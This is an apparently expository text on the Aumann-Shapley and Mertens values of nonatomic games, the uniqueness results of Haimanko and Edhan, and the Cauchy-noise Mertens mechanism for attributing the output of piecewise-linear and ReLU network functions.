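In a game with finitely many players, each player's Shapley value is the amount they add to the players who arrived before them, averaged over all orders of arrival. We can approximate a continuum by cutting the population into many small blocks and letting each block arrive at a random time between 0 and 1.

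The blocks that have arrived by time $t$ own on average a fraction $t$ of each resource. The variance of this fraction is at most $t(1-t)$ times the share of the largest block. With 10,000 equal blocks, the standard deviation at $t=1/2$ is half a percentage point. The players who have arrived are therefore a nearly perfect sample of the population, and their resources lie close to the point $(t,\dots,t)$ on the diagonal.

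If $f$ is continuously differentiable, a small block $a$ that arrives at time $t$ adds about $\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(t,\dots,t)\,\mu_i(a)$. Averaging over arrival times gives the diagonal formula of Aumann and Shapley's 1974 book:

$$\varphi v(S)=\sum_{i=1}^n \mu_i(S)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt .$$

The integrals are the Aumann-Shapley prices for the bundle $(1,\dots,1)$. Aumann and Shapley proved that they define the only value on a class of games called pNA, which consists of sums of powers of nonatomic measures and the limits of such sums. pNA contains every game in which $f$ is continuously differentiable.

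The uniqueness proof starts with games that depend on a single measure, $v(S)=g(\mu(S))$. A relabelling that preserves $\mu$ leaves such a game unchanged, so by symmetry the payoffs must be proportional to $\mu$. Efficiency then implies that the payoff to $S$ is $g(1)\,\mu(S)$. Linearity extends this result to sums of such games. Extending it to limits of those sums requires continuity, which positivity implies on pNA.

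Since the formula uses derivatives only on the diagonal, it gives the same payoffs for two games that agree on all coalitions that are nearly perfect samples, however much the games differ elsewhere. Neyman proved in 1977 that every continuous value has this property. A value is continuous if a small change in the game causes only a small change in the payoffs, where the size of a change is its total rise and fall as a coalition grows.

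### Gloves and majorities

The standard example of a kink on the diagonal is the glove game. Some players own left gloves, others own right gloves, and only pairs are worth anything, so

$$v(S)=\min\big(\mu_1(S),\mu_2(S)\big).$$

A random sample contains almost equal shares of left and right gloves. An extra glove of the slightly scarcer kind completes a pair, while an extra glove of the other kind adds nothing. For a smooth function, the sample's small deviation from the diagonal makes no difference in the limit. In the glove game, the direction of that deviation determines which kind of glove gets credit, however small the deviation is.

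Weighted majority games have a jump instead. The worth is 1 if $\mu(S)\ge q$ and 0 otherwise, as when a motion needs a fraction $q$ of a company's shares to pass. As with any threshold function, the diagonal formula gives every coalition a payoff of 0, although the total should be 1. The argument for a single measure still applies because it uses no derivatives, and it gives each coalition a payoff of $\mu(S)$.

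In 1980 Jean-François Mertens found a formula that covers this case, by changing the order of integration and differentiation. Neyman's survey gives a two-sided version for games that are functions of finitely many measures:

$$Dv(S)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac1{2\varepsilon}\int_\varepsilon^{1-\varepsilon}\Big[f\big(t\mathbf 1+\varepsilon\mu(S)\big)-f\big(t\mathbf 1-\varepsilon\mu(S)\big)\Big]dt,$$

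where $\mathbf 1=(1,\dots,1)$ and $\mu(S)$ is the list of shares. In the majority game, the bracket equals 1 over an interval of length $2\varepsilon\mu(S)$ around $q$, so the limit is $\mu(S)$.

The formula also solves the glove game with two kinds of glove. Moving forwards from the diagonal raises the minimum by $\varepsilon\min(y_1,y_2)$, where $y_i=\mu_i(S)$, and moving backwards lowers it by $\varepsilon\max(y_1,y_2)$. Averaging the two rates gives a payoff of $\tfrac12\bigl(\min(y_1,y_2)+\max(y_1,y_2)\bigr)=\tfrac12(y_1+y_2)$, so each side of the market receives half.

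With three kinds of glove, which are worth something only as a complete set, the same calculation gives

$$Dv(S)=\tfrac12\big(\min(y_1,y_2,y_3)+\max(y_1,y_2,y_3)\big).$$

The owners of each kind would receive $\tfrac12$, so the three groups together would receive $\tfrac32$. The whole market is worth only 1, so this isn't a division of the total.

Tauman (1981), in *Value on a class of non-differentiable market games*, proved that a unique value exists for glove games with a fixed number $n$ of glove types, each owned by a separate group. Symmetry nearly determines this value, because the groups are interchangeable and so each receives $1/n$. Tauman also extended the value to the smallest space that contains both these games and the smooth class pNA.

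The argument fails if the groups of owners overlap. Suppose some traders own both left gloves and hats, while separate traders own the right gloves. Swapping hats with right gloves now changes the game, so symmetry no longer determines the shares directly. Mertens (1988) wrote in *The Shapley Value in the Non Differentiable Case* that nobody knew of a value on any space containing all glove games.

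### The limit of finite games depends on how we cut the population

The obvious way to find the missing value is to divide the population into finer and finer blocks, compute the Shapley value for each division, and take the limit. If every such sequence of divisions gives the same limit, the game has an asymptotic value. All games in pNA have one, and so do majority games with a single measure, but the game with three kinds of glove does not.

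To see why, suppose that each kind has its own owners and that we divide the first group into far larger blocks than the other two. All blocks become negligible in the limit, but the first group's share of a random sample always fluctuates much more than the other groups' shares do. The payoffs therefore tend to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$, the same split as for the maximum of three inputs when the first has much more noise than the other two. If we divide all three groups equally finely, each receives a third.

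Majority games with two houses can fail in the same way. A bill passes if it wins a required fraction of the votes, the quota, in each house. If the two quotas differ, the house with the higher quota decides, because the other house reaches its quota well before. If the quotas are equal but not $\tfrac12$, there is no asymptotic value, according to Neyman's survey.

For example, suppose $q=0.7$ and the first house contains one block that is tiny but much larger than all the others. Around time 0.7, this block has arrived with probability 0.7. If it has, the first house is slightly ahead and the deciding vote comes from the second house. The second house therefore receives 0.7 and the first 0.3. Moving the large block to the second house reverses these shares. At $q=\tfrac12$, the two houses receive equal shares in both arrangements.

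Hart (1980), in *Measure-Based Values of Market Games*, restored the limit by adding a population measure to the game. Economic models often include such a measure, which counts people rather than gloves. Hart allows only divisions whose blocks contain nearly equal numbers of people. The Shapley values then converge for a large class of concave functions $f$ that double when all resources double.

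The limit uses a normal distribution. A sample's deviation from the diagonal is the sum of many small independent contributions, one from each block, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal. If $\lambda$ is the population measure and $g_i=d\mu_i/d\lambda$ is the amount of resource $i$ per head, the covariance of the deviations in resources $i$ and $j$ is proportional to

$$\int g_i\,g_j\,d\lambda .$$

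Hart interprets the resulting price as an expected equilibrium price in a random sample of the population.

Suppose 10% of the people own all the left gloves, 45% own the right gloves and 45% own the hats. Each left-glove owner holds a larger share of the supply of their good, so the supply of left gloves varies more from sample to sample. The variances for left gloves, right gloves and hats are proportional to $1/0.1$, $1/0.45$ and $1/0.45$. Each group's payoff is the probability that its good is the scarcest, which is about 0.40 for left gloves and 0.30 for each of the others.

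This answer is sensible if head counts matter, but it isn't a value under the four axioms. A coalition's worth depends only on its shares of the three goods, and some relabelling swaps the 10% group with a 45% group, so full symmetry requires that each group get a third. Hart's rule is symmetric only under relabellings that preserve the population measure.

### Why symmetry replaces the normal distribution

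Mertens' 1988 paper still uses a random deviation from the diagonal, but requires its distribution to stay the same under every relabelling of the players. This requirement is restrictive enough to determine the distribution.

Consider an infinite sequence of separate groups, with measures $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$, and let $Z_i$ be the random deviation in group $i$'s resource. Relabelling the players can produce any rearrangement of the groups, so the joint distribution of the $Z_i$ must not depend on their order. By de Finetti's theorem, the $Z_i$ behave like independent draws from one distribution, which may itself be chosen at random.

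Suppose we merge the first two groups and give the combined group the measure $\tfrac12(\mu_1+\mu_2)$. Because a continuum can be stretched, the next relabelling can turn this measure into $\mu_1$, so the average $\tfrac12(Z_1+Z_2)$ must have the same distribution as $Z_1$. The same holds for the average of any number of groups.

Normal noise fails this test, because averaging $n$ independent normal variables divides their variance by $n$. The Cauchy distribution passes it. Its density,

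$$\frac{1}{\pi(1+z^2)},$$

looks like a bell curve but has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite. Very large draws are common enough that averaging does not reduce the spread, and the average of $n$ independent Cauchy variables has exactly the same distribution as one of them.

The centre and scale of the Cauchy distribution remain free, but neither affects the payoffs. Changing the centre moves all the $Z_i$ by the same amount, which only shifts the point along the diagonal. Changing the scale moves the point nearer to or farther from the diagonal in the same direction, and the function that Mertens differentiates has the same gradient along that ray. Mertens concludes that only one probability distribution over directions is invariant under all relabellings.

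The paper calls this a weak form of uniqueness. It shows that only one distribution works if the value is an average over perturbations, but it does not rule out other kinds of value.

### How Mertens builds the value

The construction has four steps:

1. Replace $v(S)$ by $\tfrac12\big[v(S)-v(I\setminus S)+v(I)\big]$, where $I\setminus S$ contains everyone outside $S$. This averages what $S$ is worth alone with what it adds to everyone else.
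2. Extend the game to partial participation, so that each player can take part to any degree between 0 and 1. In a vector measure game, this means inserting the resulting shares in $f$.
3. Start from a perfect sample of size $t$, move a small distance away from it in both directions, average the rate of change over $t$, and let the distance shrink to zero. This is the 1980 formula. If the result is additive, so that the payoffs of separate coalitions add up, it is the value.
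4. If the result is not additive, take its directional derivative at a random Cauchy-distributed point instead of on the diagonal, and average.

For three kinds of glove, step 3 gives the function found above, half the sum of the smallest and the largest share. At a random point with no ties, this function has slope $\tfrac12$ in the smallest coordinate, $\tfrac12$ in the largest and 0 in the middle one. If the owners are separate, each coordinate has probability $\tfrac13$ of being the smallest and $\tfrac13$ of being the largest. Each group therefore receives $\tfrac13$, which agrees with Tauman.

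Step 4 avoids the problem that integrated gradients has when its path lies inside a kink. For vector measure games of bounded variation, the function from step 3 is Lipschitz continuous, so each directional derivative exists except on a set of measure zero. A random point with a continuous distribution almost never lands in that set. The smoothness of the Cauchy density also makes the averaged derivatives additive, even though the function itself is not.

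The value covers all games that combine finitely many nonatomic measures by addition, multiplication, maxima and minima, and so it covers every piecewise-linear function of such measures. It also covers games with finitely many players, majority games with several houses and equal quotas, and every nonatomic market game. It is continuous and agrees with the diagonal formula on smooth games.

The Mertens value also appears in the theory of finite games. *Shapley values non negatively weighted TU games* (2022) describes Casajus and Wiese's rule for games in which each player represents a type of agent and has a weight equal to the size of that type's population. If we model all the agents as a continuum, the Mertens value gives each type what the rule gives its representative. Suppose that three types are productive only in equal numbers and that their populations have sizes 1, 1 and 2. The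 third type is never scarce in a large sample, so it receives nothing, and the other two receive $\tfrac12$ each.

### When the limit itself does not exist

Some continuous functions oscillate too much for step 3. Neyman's survey gives the example

$$f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)\,\sin\ln|x_1-x_2| ,$$

with $f=0$ on the diagonal. It is Lipschitz continuous, but as $\varepsilon$ shrinks its rate of change near the diagonal keeps swinging up and down and never settles. Mertens' derivative therefore does not exist.

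Neyman proved in *Values of non-atomic vector measure games* (2001) that a value exists even for such games. The theorem has only two conditions. The game must have bounded variation, meaning that it is the difference of two games in which adding players to a coalition never lowers its worth. The function $f$ must also be continuous at the two ends of the diagonal, though it may jump in between.

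Neyman's method moves a distance of order $\delta^2$ from the diagonal in a random direction $x$, drawn from Mertens' distribution, and then takes a much smaller step of order $\delta^3$ towards the coalition $S$. Up to a correction near the ends of the diagonal, the payoff at scale $\delta$ is the average over $x$ of

$$\int_0^1\frac{f\big(t\mathbf 1+\delta^2x+\delta^3\mu(S)\big)-f\big(t\mathbf 1+\delta^2x\big)}{\delta^3}\,dt .$$

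For a fixed $\delta$ this rule violates the axioms, but the violations disappear as $\delta$ goes to zero. If the payoffs have no ordinary limit, Neyman uses a generalized limit, or Banach limit, which assigns a number to every bounded function of $\delta$. It preserves sums and order, and it equals the ordinary limit whenever there is one. Many generalized limits exist, and they can assign different numbers to the same oscillating function.

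This choice can affect the payoffs. The following calculation is new and applies Neyman's formula to the oscillating function above, with separate owners for the two resources. For small $\delta$, the payoffs are close to $c(\delta)\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)$, where

$$c(\delta)=\frac{\sin\ln(2\delta^2)+\cos\ln(2\delta^2)}{\cosh(\pi/2)} .$$

As $\delta$ shrinks, $c(\delta)$ keeps oscillating between about $-0.56$ and $0.56$, and each number in this range equals some generalized limit of $c(\delta)$. Each of these limits gives a rule that satisfies all four axioms, so the axioms do not determine a unique value on the full class of games that Neyman's theorem covers.

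Neyman had asked whether this value agrees with Mertens' apart from the choice of limit. Edhan (2013), in *Values of nondifferentiable vector measure games*, proved that it does, using new diagonal formulas for both values. The two values coincide for every game to which both constructions apply and for which the generalized limit is an ordinary limit. The oscillating example lies outside Mertens' domain, so it does not conflict with this theorem.

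### Market games and the core

The Mertens value has a second justification for market games, in which a coalition's worth is the greatest total benefit its members can obtain by trading among themselves. These games are concave, and doubling everyone's resources doubles the worth.

The core of a game is the set of divisions of $v(I)$ that give every coalition $S$ at least $v(S)$, so that no coalition can gain by leaving. In a smooth market game, the only division in the core is the Aumann-Shapley value. A kink on the diagonal makes the core larger. For two kinds of glove, it contains every division $a\mu_1+(1-a)\mu_2$ with $a$ between 0 and 1. For three kinds with separate owners, it is a triangle, and each corner gives everything to the owners of one kind.

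These sets consist of the candidate gradients at the kink, as in the Clarke subdifferential, so choosing a point in the core means choosing how to split the credit there. Hart proved in 1977 that if a non-negative market game has an asymptotic value, it must be the core's centre of symmetry. This also explains why the limit fails for three kinds of glove, where the core is a triangle and has no such centre. For two kinds, the core is a segment and the limit is its midpoint.

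Mertens' value always lies in the core. If the core has finitely many dimensions, we can draw a random linear function from Mertens' distribution and find the point of the core where it is lowest, which is almost always a single corner or other extreme point. Mertens' value is the average of these points. Hart's measure-based value is the same average with a normal distribution instead. Both averages lie in the core because the core is convex.

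Haimanko (2001), in *Payoffs in Nondifferentiable Perfectly Competitive TU Economies*, points out that any two market games with the same core have the same Mertens value. The core of a perfectly competitive market is the set of its competitive payoffs, so the value is also one of the payoffs that market prices could produce.

### How far uniqueness reaches

Showing that the axioms allow only the Mertens value is harder than showing that they allow it. Haimanko did so for finite-type market games, which have finitely many types of trader, each with its own preferences and initial goods. The theorem uses four conditions: efficiency, symmetry, additivity for two markets with the same population, and contraction, which requires that the distance between two payoffs never exceed the distance between the two games. Together these conditions imply that the payoffs lie in the core, although none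 of them refers to it.

Haimanko's paper states that uniqueness was unknown on the larger spaces where the diagonal formula fails, including the space that all market games generate. The proof relies on separate groups of players, and it doesn't cover a glove market in which traders hold left and right gloves in infinitely many proportions.

*Values of vector measure market games and their representations* (Edhan, 2015) removes that restriction by proving that the Mertens value is the only continuous value on the space of market games that depend on finitely many measures, whether or not the measures overlap. If $f$ is also Lipschitz continuous, the four basic axioms imply uniqueness without the assumption that the value is continuous.

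Edhan first proves that every value on the Lipschitz games is an average of marginal contributions, and then compares a market function $f$ with a simpler function $h$, the directional derivative of $f$ at the point $(1,\dots,1)$. An earlier theorem had established that the value is unique for games of the form $h(\mu(S))$. Because the value is an average of marginal contributions, each coalition receives at least as much under $f$ as under $h$. The two games have the same total worth, so each coalition must receive the same amount under both.

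| Games | Status of the value |
|---|---|
| smooth games (pNA) | unique (Aumann and Shapley) |
| glove games with a fixed number of kinds and separate owners | unique (Tauman) |
| piecewise-linear functions of mutually singular measures | unique (Haimanko) |
| finite-type market games | unique if the contraction axiom holds (Haimanko) |
| market games with finitely many, possibly overlapping measures | unique if continuous (Edhan) |
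| all games in Mertens' domain | exists; only the distribution of the perturbations is known to be unique |
| all games in Neyman's domain | exists; not unique, by the calculation above |

As in cost sharing, a value that is unique on one class of games may not be unique on a smaller class. Hart and Neyman (1988), in *Values of Non-Atomic Vector Measure Games*, construct spaces on which a value of $f(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n)$ need not be a linear combination of the measures $\mu_i$. This can happen even for smooth market games, even though the value on all of pNA is unique. Such payoffs need not come from prices, so two traders with the same goods could receive different payoffs.

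Edhan calls removing the separate-groups assumption a milestone on the way to the space of all market games, which includes markets that no finite list of measures can describe. Mertens' value is defined on that whole space, but neither Haimanko's theorem nor Edhan's shows that it is unique there.

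## Do the axioms single out one rule for piecewise-linear functions?

The axioms single out one rule if they include consistency and the rule covers functions of any number of inputs. In *Cost sharing*, Haimanko proved that exactly one rule satisfies the five axioms for piecewise-linear costs, even when the straight line lies entirely within a kink. This rule, which Haimanko calls the Mertens mechanism, turns Mertens' value into a list of prices. The formula comes from game theory, where in 2001 its uniqueness was known only for finite-type market games, so the proof works directly from the cost-sharing axioms.

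### The theorem

Let $p_j(f,a)$ be the price per unit of good $j$ when the cost function is $f$ and the firm produces the quantities $a=(a_1,\dots,a_k)$, all of them positive. In symbols, the five axioms are:

- *Completeness*: $\sum_j a_j\,p_j(f,a)=f(a)$.
- *Additivity*: $p_j(f+g,a)=p_j(f,a)+p_j(g,a)$.
- *Consistency*: suppose the goods fall into groups and the cost depends only on the group totals $\pi(x)$. Then each good has the price of its group, so $p_j(f\circ\pi,b)=p_i(f,\pi(b))$ for every good $j$ in group $i$.
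- *Rescaling invariance*: if $g(x)=f(\alpha_1x_1,\dots,\alpha_kx_k)$ with every $\alpha_j$ positive, then $p_j\big(g,(a_1/\alpha_1,\dots,a_k/\alpha_k)\big)=\alpha_j\,p_j(f,a)$.
- *Monotonicity*: if $f-g$ never falls as quantities rise, then $p_j(f,a)\ge p_j(g,a)$.

The theorem holds on each of two classes of cost functions that are zero at zero. The first contains the continuous, non-decreasing, piecewise-linear functions. The second contains the convex Lipschitz functions whose marginal costs never fall when the firm scales up production in fixed proportions. Haimanko's 1999 discussion paper includes a third class, convex costs with constant returns to scale, which the published article covers in a remark. Capital requirements proportional to a bank's size, like those of the bank with two divisions, belong to this third class.

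On each class, the only rule that satisfies the axioms is

$$p_j(f,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^1 df\big(ta,\;a*X,\;e_j\big)\,dt\right].$$

Here $X_1,\dots,X_k$ are independent standard Cauchy variables, $a*X$ is the vector $(a_1X_1,\dots,a_kX_k)$, and $e_j$ is one unit of good $j$. The attribution to good $j$ is its price times its quantity, $a_j\,p_j(f,a)$.

### How to read the formula

The expression $df(x,y,z)$ is a derivative of a derivative. The ordinary directional derivative

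$$df(x,y)=\lim_{\varepsilon\downarrow0}\frac{f(x+\varepsilon y)-f(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

is the slope of $f$ at $x$ in the direction $y$. As $y$ varies, it traces out the shape of $f$ under unlimited magnification around $x$. The double derivative $df(x,y,z)$ is the slope of that magnified shape at the point $y$, in the direction $z$.

For a piecewise-linear function, this has a simple meaning. A tiny step from $x$ in the direction $y$ normally ends inside one of the linear pieces that meet at $x$, and $df(x,y,z)$ is the slope of that piece in the direction $z$. If the pieces that meet at the path point $ta$ have gradients $g_1,g_2,\dots$, the formula becomes

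$$p_j(f,a)=\int_0^1\sum_m P_m(t)\,g_{m,j}\,dt ,$$

where $P_m(t)$ is the probability that the random direction $a*X$ points into piece $m$. When the path only crosses kinks, a single piece surrounds almost every point of it and has probability 1, so the formula reduces to integrated gradients.

Completeness holds because pieces that share a stretch of the path have the same slope along it. Consistency depends on the Cauchy distribution. If two interchangeable goods have quantities $b_1$ and $b_2$, their combined noise $b_1X_1+b_2X_2$ has the same distribution as $(b_1+b_2)X_1$, which is the noise of a single good with the combined quantity.

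### Two pieces: the average of the gradients

Suppose two pieces with gradients $g$ and $h$ meet along the path. Reversing the sign of $X$ moves the random step from one piece to the other. If the distribution of $X$ is symmetric under this reversal and the step never lands exactly on the border, each piece has probability $\tfrac12$, so the prices are $\tfrac12(g+h)$. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the attributions are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

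The axioms give the same answer without any reference to noise, and without symmetry between all the goods. Take $f=\max(3x_1,\;x_2+2x_3)$ at $(1,1,1)$, which costs 3:

1. Change the units so that the cost is $\max(u_1,\;u_2+u_3)$, with quantities 3, 1 and 2.
2. Merge the last two goods, which consistency allows. The cost is now the larger of two quantities, and both equal 3.
3. By symmetry and completeness, each side pays 1.5, or $\tfrac12$ per unit.
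4. Undo the merger. The second good pays $0.5$ for its one unit and the third pays $1$ for its two.

The result, $(1.5,\,0.5,\,1)$, is the average of the gradients $(3,0,0)$ and $(0,1,2)$.

If only two inputs change between the baseline and the input, the path has two sides. The Mertens mechanism then averages the gradients on those two sides, whatever the function looks like elsewhere.

### Three pieces: the distribution matters

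For $\max(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ at $(1,1,1)$, Cauchy noise and independent normal noise both give each input $\tfrac13$. They give different results when we split good 1 into two interchangeable halves. The cost is then $\max(y_1+y_2,\,x_2,\,x_3)$, with quantities $\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1,1$, and consistency requires the two halves to receive a total of $\tfrac13$.

With Cauchy noise they do. With normal noise whose standard deviation is proportional to each quantity, the halves partly cancel each other's fluctuations. Their combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{1/4+1/4}\approx0.71$ instead of 1, and the probability that their sum is the largest of the three falls to

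$$\frac14+\frac{\arcsin(1/3)}{2\pi}\approx0.304 .$$

The other two goods receive about 0.348 each. Splitting good 1 into ten equal parts would reduce its total share to 0.264, and finer splits would bring it towards $\tfrac14$.

A bank division could exploit this. Suppose three divisions each face their own loss scenario, and the bank allocates capital by averaging over random orders of growth, with the same number of steps for every division. The limit of this procedure uses normal noise. A division could then cut its charge from a third of the capital to 30.4% by splitting itself on paper into two equal halves.

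Normal noise can satisfy consistency if its variance, rather than its standard deviation, is proportional to the quantity, because the variances of independent variables add. But that rule depends on the units. If we measure good 1 in quarts instead of gallons, 1 gallon becomes 4 quarts, and the standard deviation of its noise falls from 1 gallon to 2 quarts, or half a gallon. Good 1's share of $\max(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ then drops from $\tfrac13$ to about 0.282.

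| Noise in each good | Rescaling invariance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| normal, standard deviation proportional to quantity | holds | fails |
| normal, variance proportional to quantity | fails | holds |
| Cauchy, width proportional to quantity | holds | holds |

All three rules satisfy completeness, additivity and monotonicity on piecewise-linear functions. The two rules with normal noise therefore show that the theorem needs both consistency and rescaling invariance.

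### Why no other rule fits

The proof starts with an arbitrary rule that satisfies the axioms. Rescaling invariance lets us set every quantity to 1, so the path is the diagonal from $(0,\dots,0)$ to $(1,\dots,1)$.

Haimanko first extends the rule to differences of cost functions by setting $p(f-g)=p(f)-p(g)$. Additivity guarantees that the result is the same for every pair $f,g$ with the same difference. Adding a steep enough linear function makes any piecewise-linear function non-decreasing, so the extended rule covers all piecewise-linear functions that are zero at zero, including those that fall as an input rises.

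Bounding the slope above and below by continuous functions fails when a kink contains the diagonal. Haimanko therefore replaces the cube's diagonal with a thin tube. A point on the tube consists of a position $t$ along the diagonal and a direction $y$ perpendicular to it. Points that approach position $t$ from direction $y$ now converge to $(t,y)$.

For two inputs, the tube is a pair of lines, one on each side of the diagonal. The slope of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ in $x_1$ is 1 on one line and 0 on the other, so it is continuous along each. For three inputs, the tube is the surface of a cylinder. A kink that contains the diagonal meets this surface only in lines along the cylinder's length, where two linear pieces meet.

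The slopes of a function that is zero at zero determine the function, so they determine its prices. By monotonicity, non-negative slopes give non-negative prices. The Riesz theorem then gives a probability measure on the cube and the tube, and the price of good $j$ is the average of the slope in good $j$ under this measure. The formula holds for continuous slopes. Squeezing a slope between continuous functions extends the formula to slopes that are continuous at almost every point under the measure.

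**All the weight lies on the tube, evenly along its length.** This follows from functions whose kinks the diagonal crosses but never runs along, because the 1984 uniqueness theorem for transportation costs already gives their prices. The theorem covers only kinks with non-negative weights, but that is enough here because the functions it covers can approximate polynomials, and any weight away from the diagonal would change the price of some polynomial.

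**Opposite directions have equal weight.** The argument for $\max(3x_1,x_2+2x_3)$ works for any two linear pieces that meet along the diagonal, so almost every plane through the diagonal has half of the weight on each side. A known theorem about measures on spheres then implies that reversing all the directions leaves the measure unchanged.

**Consistency links problems of different sizes.** Take a problem with $k$ goods and replace $x_j$ with the mixture $\alpha x_{k+1}+(1-\alpha)x_j$, where $x_{k+1}$ is a new good. By consistency and rescaling invariance, the new good's price is $\alpha$ times the old price of good $j$. So if we draw a random direction from the measure for $k+1$ goods and mix two of its coordinates in the proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, the result must have the same distribution as a direction drawn from the measure for $k$ goods. Letting $\alpha$ shrink to zero shows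 that we can also drop a coordinate, as long as at least three remain. It follows that all goods share the same measure and that the order of the coordinates doesn't matter.

**Only the Cauchy distribution passes.** This step comes from a lemma in Haimanko's paper on market games, which adapts an idea of Mertens. A direction around the diagonal fixes the coordinates $x_i$ only up to a common shift and a common positive factor. Haimanko therefore works with

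$$z_i=\frac{x_i-x_4}{w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3},\qquad w_1+w_2+w_3=0,\quad i\ge5,$$

which neither a shift nor a change of scale affects. Because dropping a coordinate never changes the distribution of the others, the $z_i$ for all problem sizes fit together into one infinite sequence. The order of this sequence doesn't matter, so de Finetti's theorem again allows us to treat its terms as independent draws from one distribution.

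By consistency, $\alpha z_5+(1-\alpha)z_6$ has the same distribution as $z_5$ for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Apart from constants, which would put the random point back on the diagonal, only Cauchy variables have this property. Their centre and width may vary, but both cancel in the ratios $(z_i-z_5)/(z_6-z_5)$. These ratios determine the direction up to reversal, and opposite directions have equal weight, so the distribution of the ratios determines the distribution of directions. The same argument applies to every initial stretch of the tube, so the distribution of directions is the same at every position $t$.

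A Cauchy-distributed direction almost never points exactly along the border between two pieces. The slopes of every piecewise-linear function are therefore continuous at almost every point of the tube, and the weighted average, which is the Mertens mechanism, gives the function's prices.

### At equal quantities, the rule returns the Shapley value

The Lovász extension turns a finite cooperative game $v$ into a piecewise-linear function in which each player $i$ can take part to any degree $x_i$. Casajus and Kramm (2022), in *The Dual Lovász-Shapley Value and the Shapley2 Value*, write it as

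$$Lv(x)=\sum_{T}\Delta_T\,\min_{i\in T}x_i ,$$

where $\Delta_T$ is the Harsanyi dividend of coalition $T$, the part of its worth that no smaller coalition inside it already produces.

Suppose players 1 and 2 together earn 6, all three earn 9, and every other coalition earns nothing. The only non-zero dividends are 6 for players 1 and 2 and 3 for the full group, so

$$Lv(x)=6\min(x_1,x_2)+3\min(x_1,x_2,x_3).$$

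This function is linear on each region where the ranking of the players by participation is fixed. Where $x_1>x_2>x_3$, it equals $6x_2+3x_3$, with gradient $(0,6,3)$. If the players arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, their marginal contributions are also 0, 6 and 3.

All six regions meet along the diagonal, so integrated gradients has no answer at $(1,1,1)$. The Mertens mechanism steps off the diagonal in a random direction, which puts the players in a random order, and all six orders are equally likely. The result is the average marginal contribution over all orders, or the Shapley value:

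| Order | Gradient |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | $(0,6,3)$ |
| 1, 3, 2 | $(0,9,0)$ |
| 2, 1, 3 | $(6,0,3)$ |
| 2, 3, 1 | $(9,0,0)$ |
| 3, 1, 2 | $(0,9,0)$ |
| 3, 2, 1 | $(9,0,0)$ |
| average | $(4,4,1)$ |

The same reasoning works for every finite game, and for any noise that makes all orders equally likely. Casajus and Kramm show that it also works if the extension uses maxima instead of minima.

The rule differs from the Shapley value when the quantities are unequal. If all the quantities differ, the path lies inside a single region, and each player receives their quantity times their marginal contribution when players join in a single order, from largest quantity to smallest. In the example above, player 1 receives the whole total of $8.991$ at $(0.999,\,1,\,1.001)$ but only 4 at $(1,1,1)$. The Mertens mechanism fills the gaps in integrated gradients, but the attributions still jump around them.

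### From cost functions to ReLU networks

For piecewise-linear functions, Haimanko's theorem still assumes a baseline of zero and costs that never fall as an input rises. Four steps, similar to those that Lundstrom and colleagues use for smooth models, remove these restrictions for a network $F$ made of affine layers, ReLUs and max pooling:

1. *Drop the unchanged inputs.* They receive zero, and the network becomes a function of the inputs that do change.
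2. *Move the baseline to zero.* Measure each remaining input by its distance from its baseline value, in the direction in which it moves, and subtract $F(x')$ from the output. This requires the version of rescaling invariance that also covers shifts and reflections.
3. *Add a linear function* steep enough to make the result non-decreasing, and apply the theorem.
4. *Subtract the attributions of the linear function*, which are the amounts it contributes through each input.

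For example, let

$$F=\max(2x_1,\;7-x_2)-3x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3),$$

with baseline $(1,5,0)$ and input $(3,1,0)$. The output falls from $-1$ to $-3$. On the straight line, $2x_1$ and $7-x_2$ both equal $2+4t$, so the path lies inside a kink.

The third input doesn't change, so it drops out, along with its kink at $x_3=0$. Setting $y_1=x_1-1$ and $y_2=5-x_2$ turns the rest into $\max(2y_1,y_2)-3y_1$, with quantities 2 and 4. Adding $3y_1$ leaves $\max(2y_1,y_2)$, whose prices are the average of $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, or $(1,\tfrac12)$. Multiplying by the quantities gives $(2,2)$. Subtracting the linear function's contribution, $3\times2=6$, from the first entry gives the attributions $(-4,\,2,\,0)$, which sum to $-2$, the change in $F$.

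These steps lead to a formula that applies directly to the network. With $\Delta x=x-x'$,

$$A_i(F)=\Delta x_i\;\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^1 dF\big(x'+t\,\Delta x,\;\Delta x*X,\;e_i\big)\,dt\right].$$

The table applies it to functions that were problematic earlier, each on the path from all zeros to all ones. In the last row, the path only crosses a kink.

| Function | Integrated gradients | Mertens mechanism |
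|---|---|---|
| $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | undefined | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ | undefined | $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ |
| $\lvert x_1-x_2\rvert$ | undefined | $(0,0)$ |
| median of $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | $(0,0,0)$ | $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-1)$ | $(\tfrac43,\tfrac23)$ | $(\tfrac43,\tfrac23)$ |

The attributions for the maximum equal the sum of the attributions for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $x_2$, as additivity requires. The rule that takes the shortest candidate gradient failed this test.

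A program could estimate the formula by shifting the path a tiny distance sideways in a random direction, integrating the gradient along the shifted path, and averaging over many directions. Only the direction matters, so the program can shorten the very large vectors that Cauchy draws produce. Pairing each draw with its opposite gives the exact answer where only two pieces meet. On the shifted path, the accidental ties disappear and automatic differentiation returns the network's true gradient, so the result does not depend on how the programmer wrote the maximum.

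If four identical, non-overlapping image patches tie for the largest response in a max-pooling window, each would receive a quarter of the credit, instead of the first receiving all of it.

### The missing axiom in machine learning

None of the characterizations in Lundstrom and Razaviyayn uses consistency. The closest axiom is proportionality, which corresponds to merging all the inputs into one. Consistency also applies when only some of the inputs are merged. If a loan model uses salary and bonus only through their sum, consistency requires their attributions to add up to the attribution that total income would receive as a single input.

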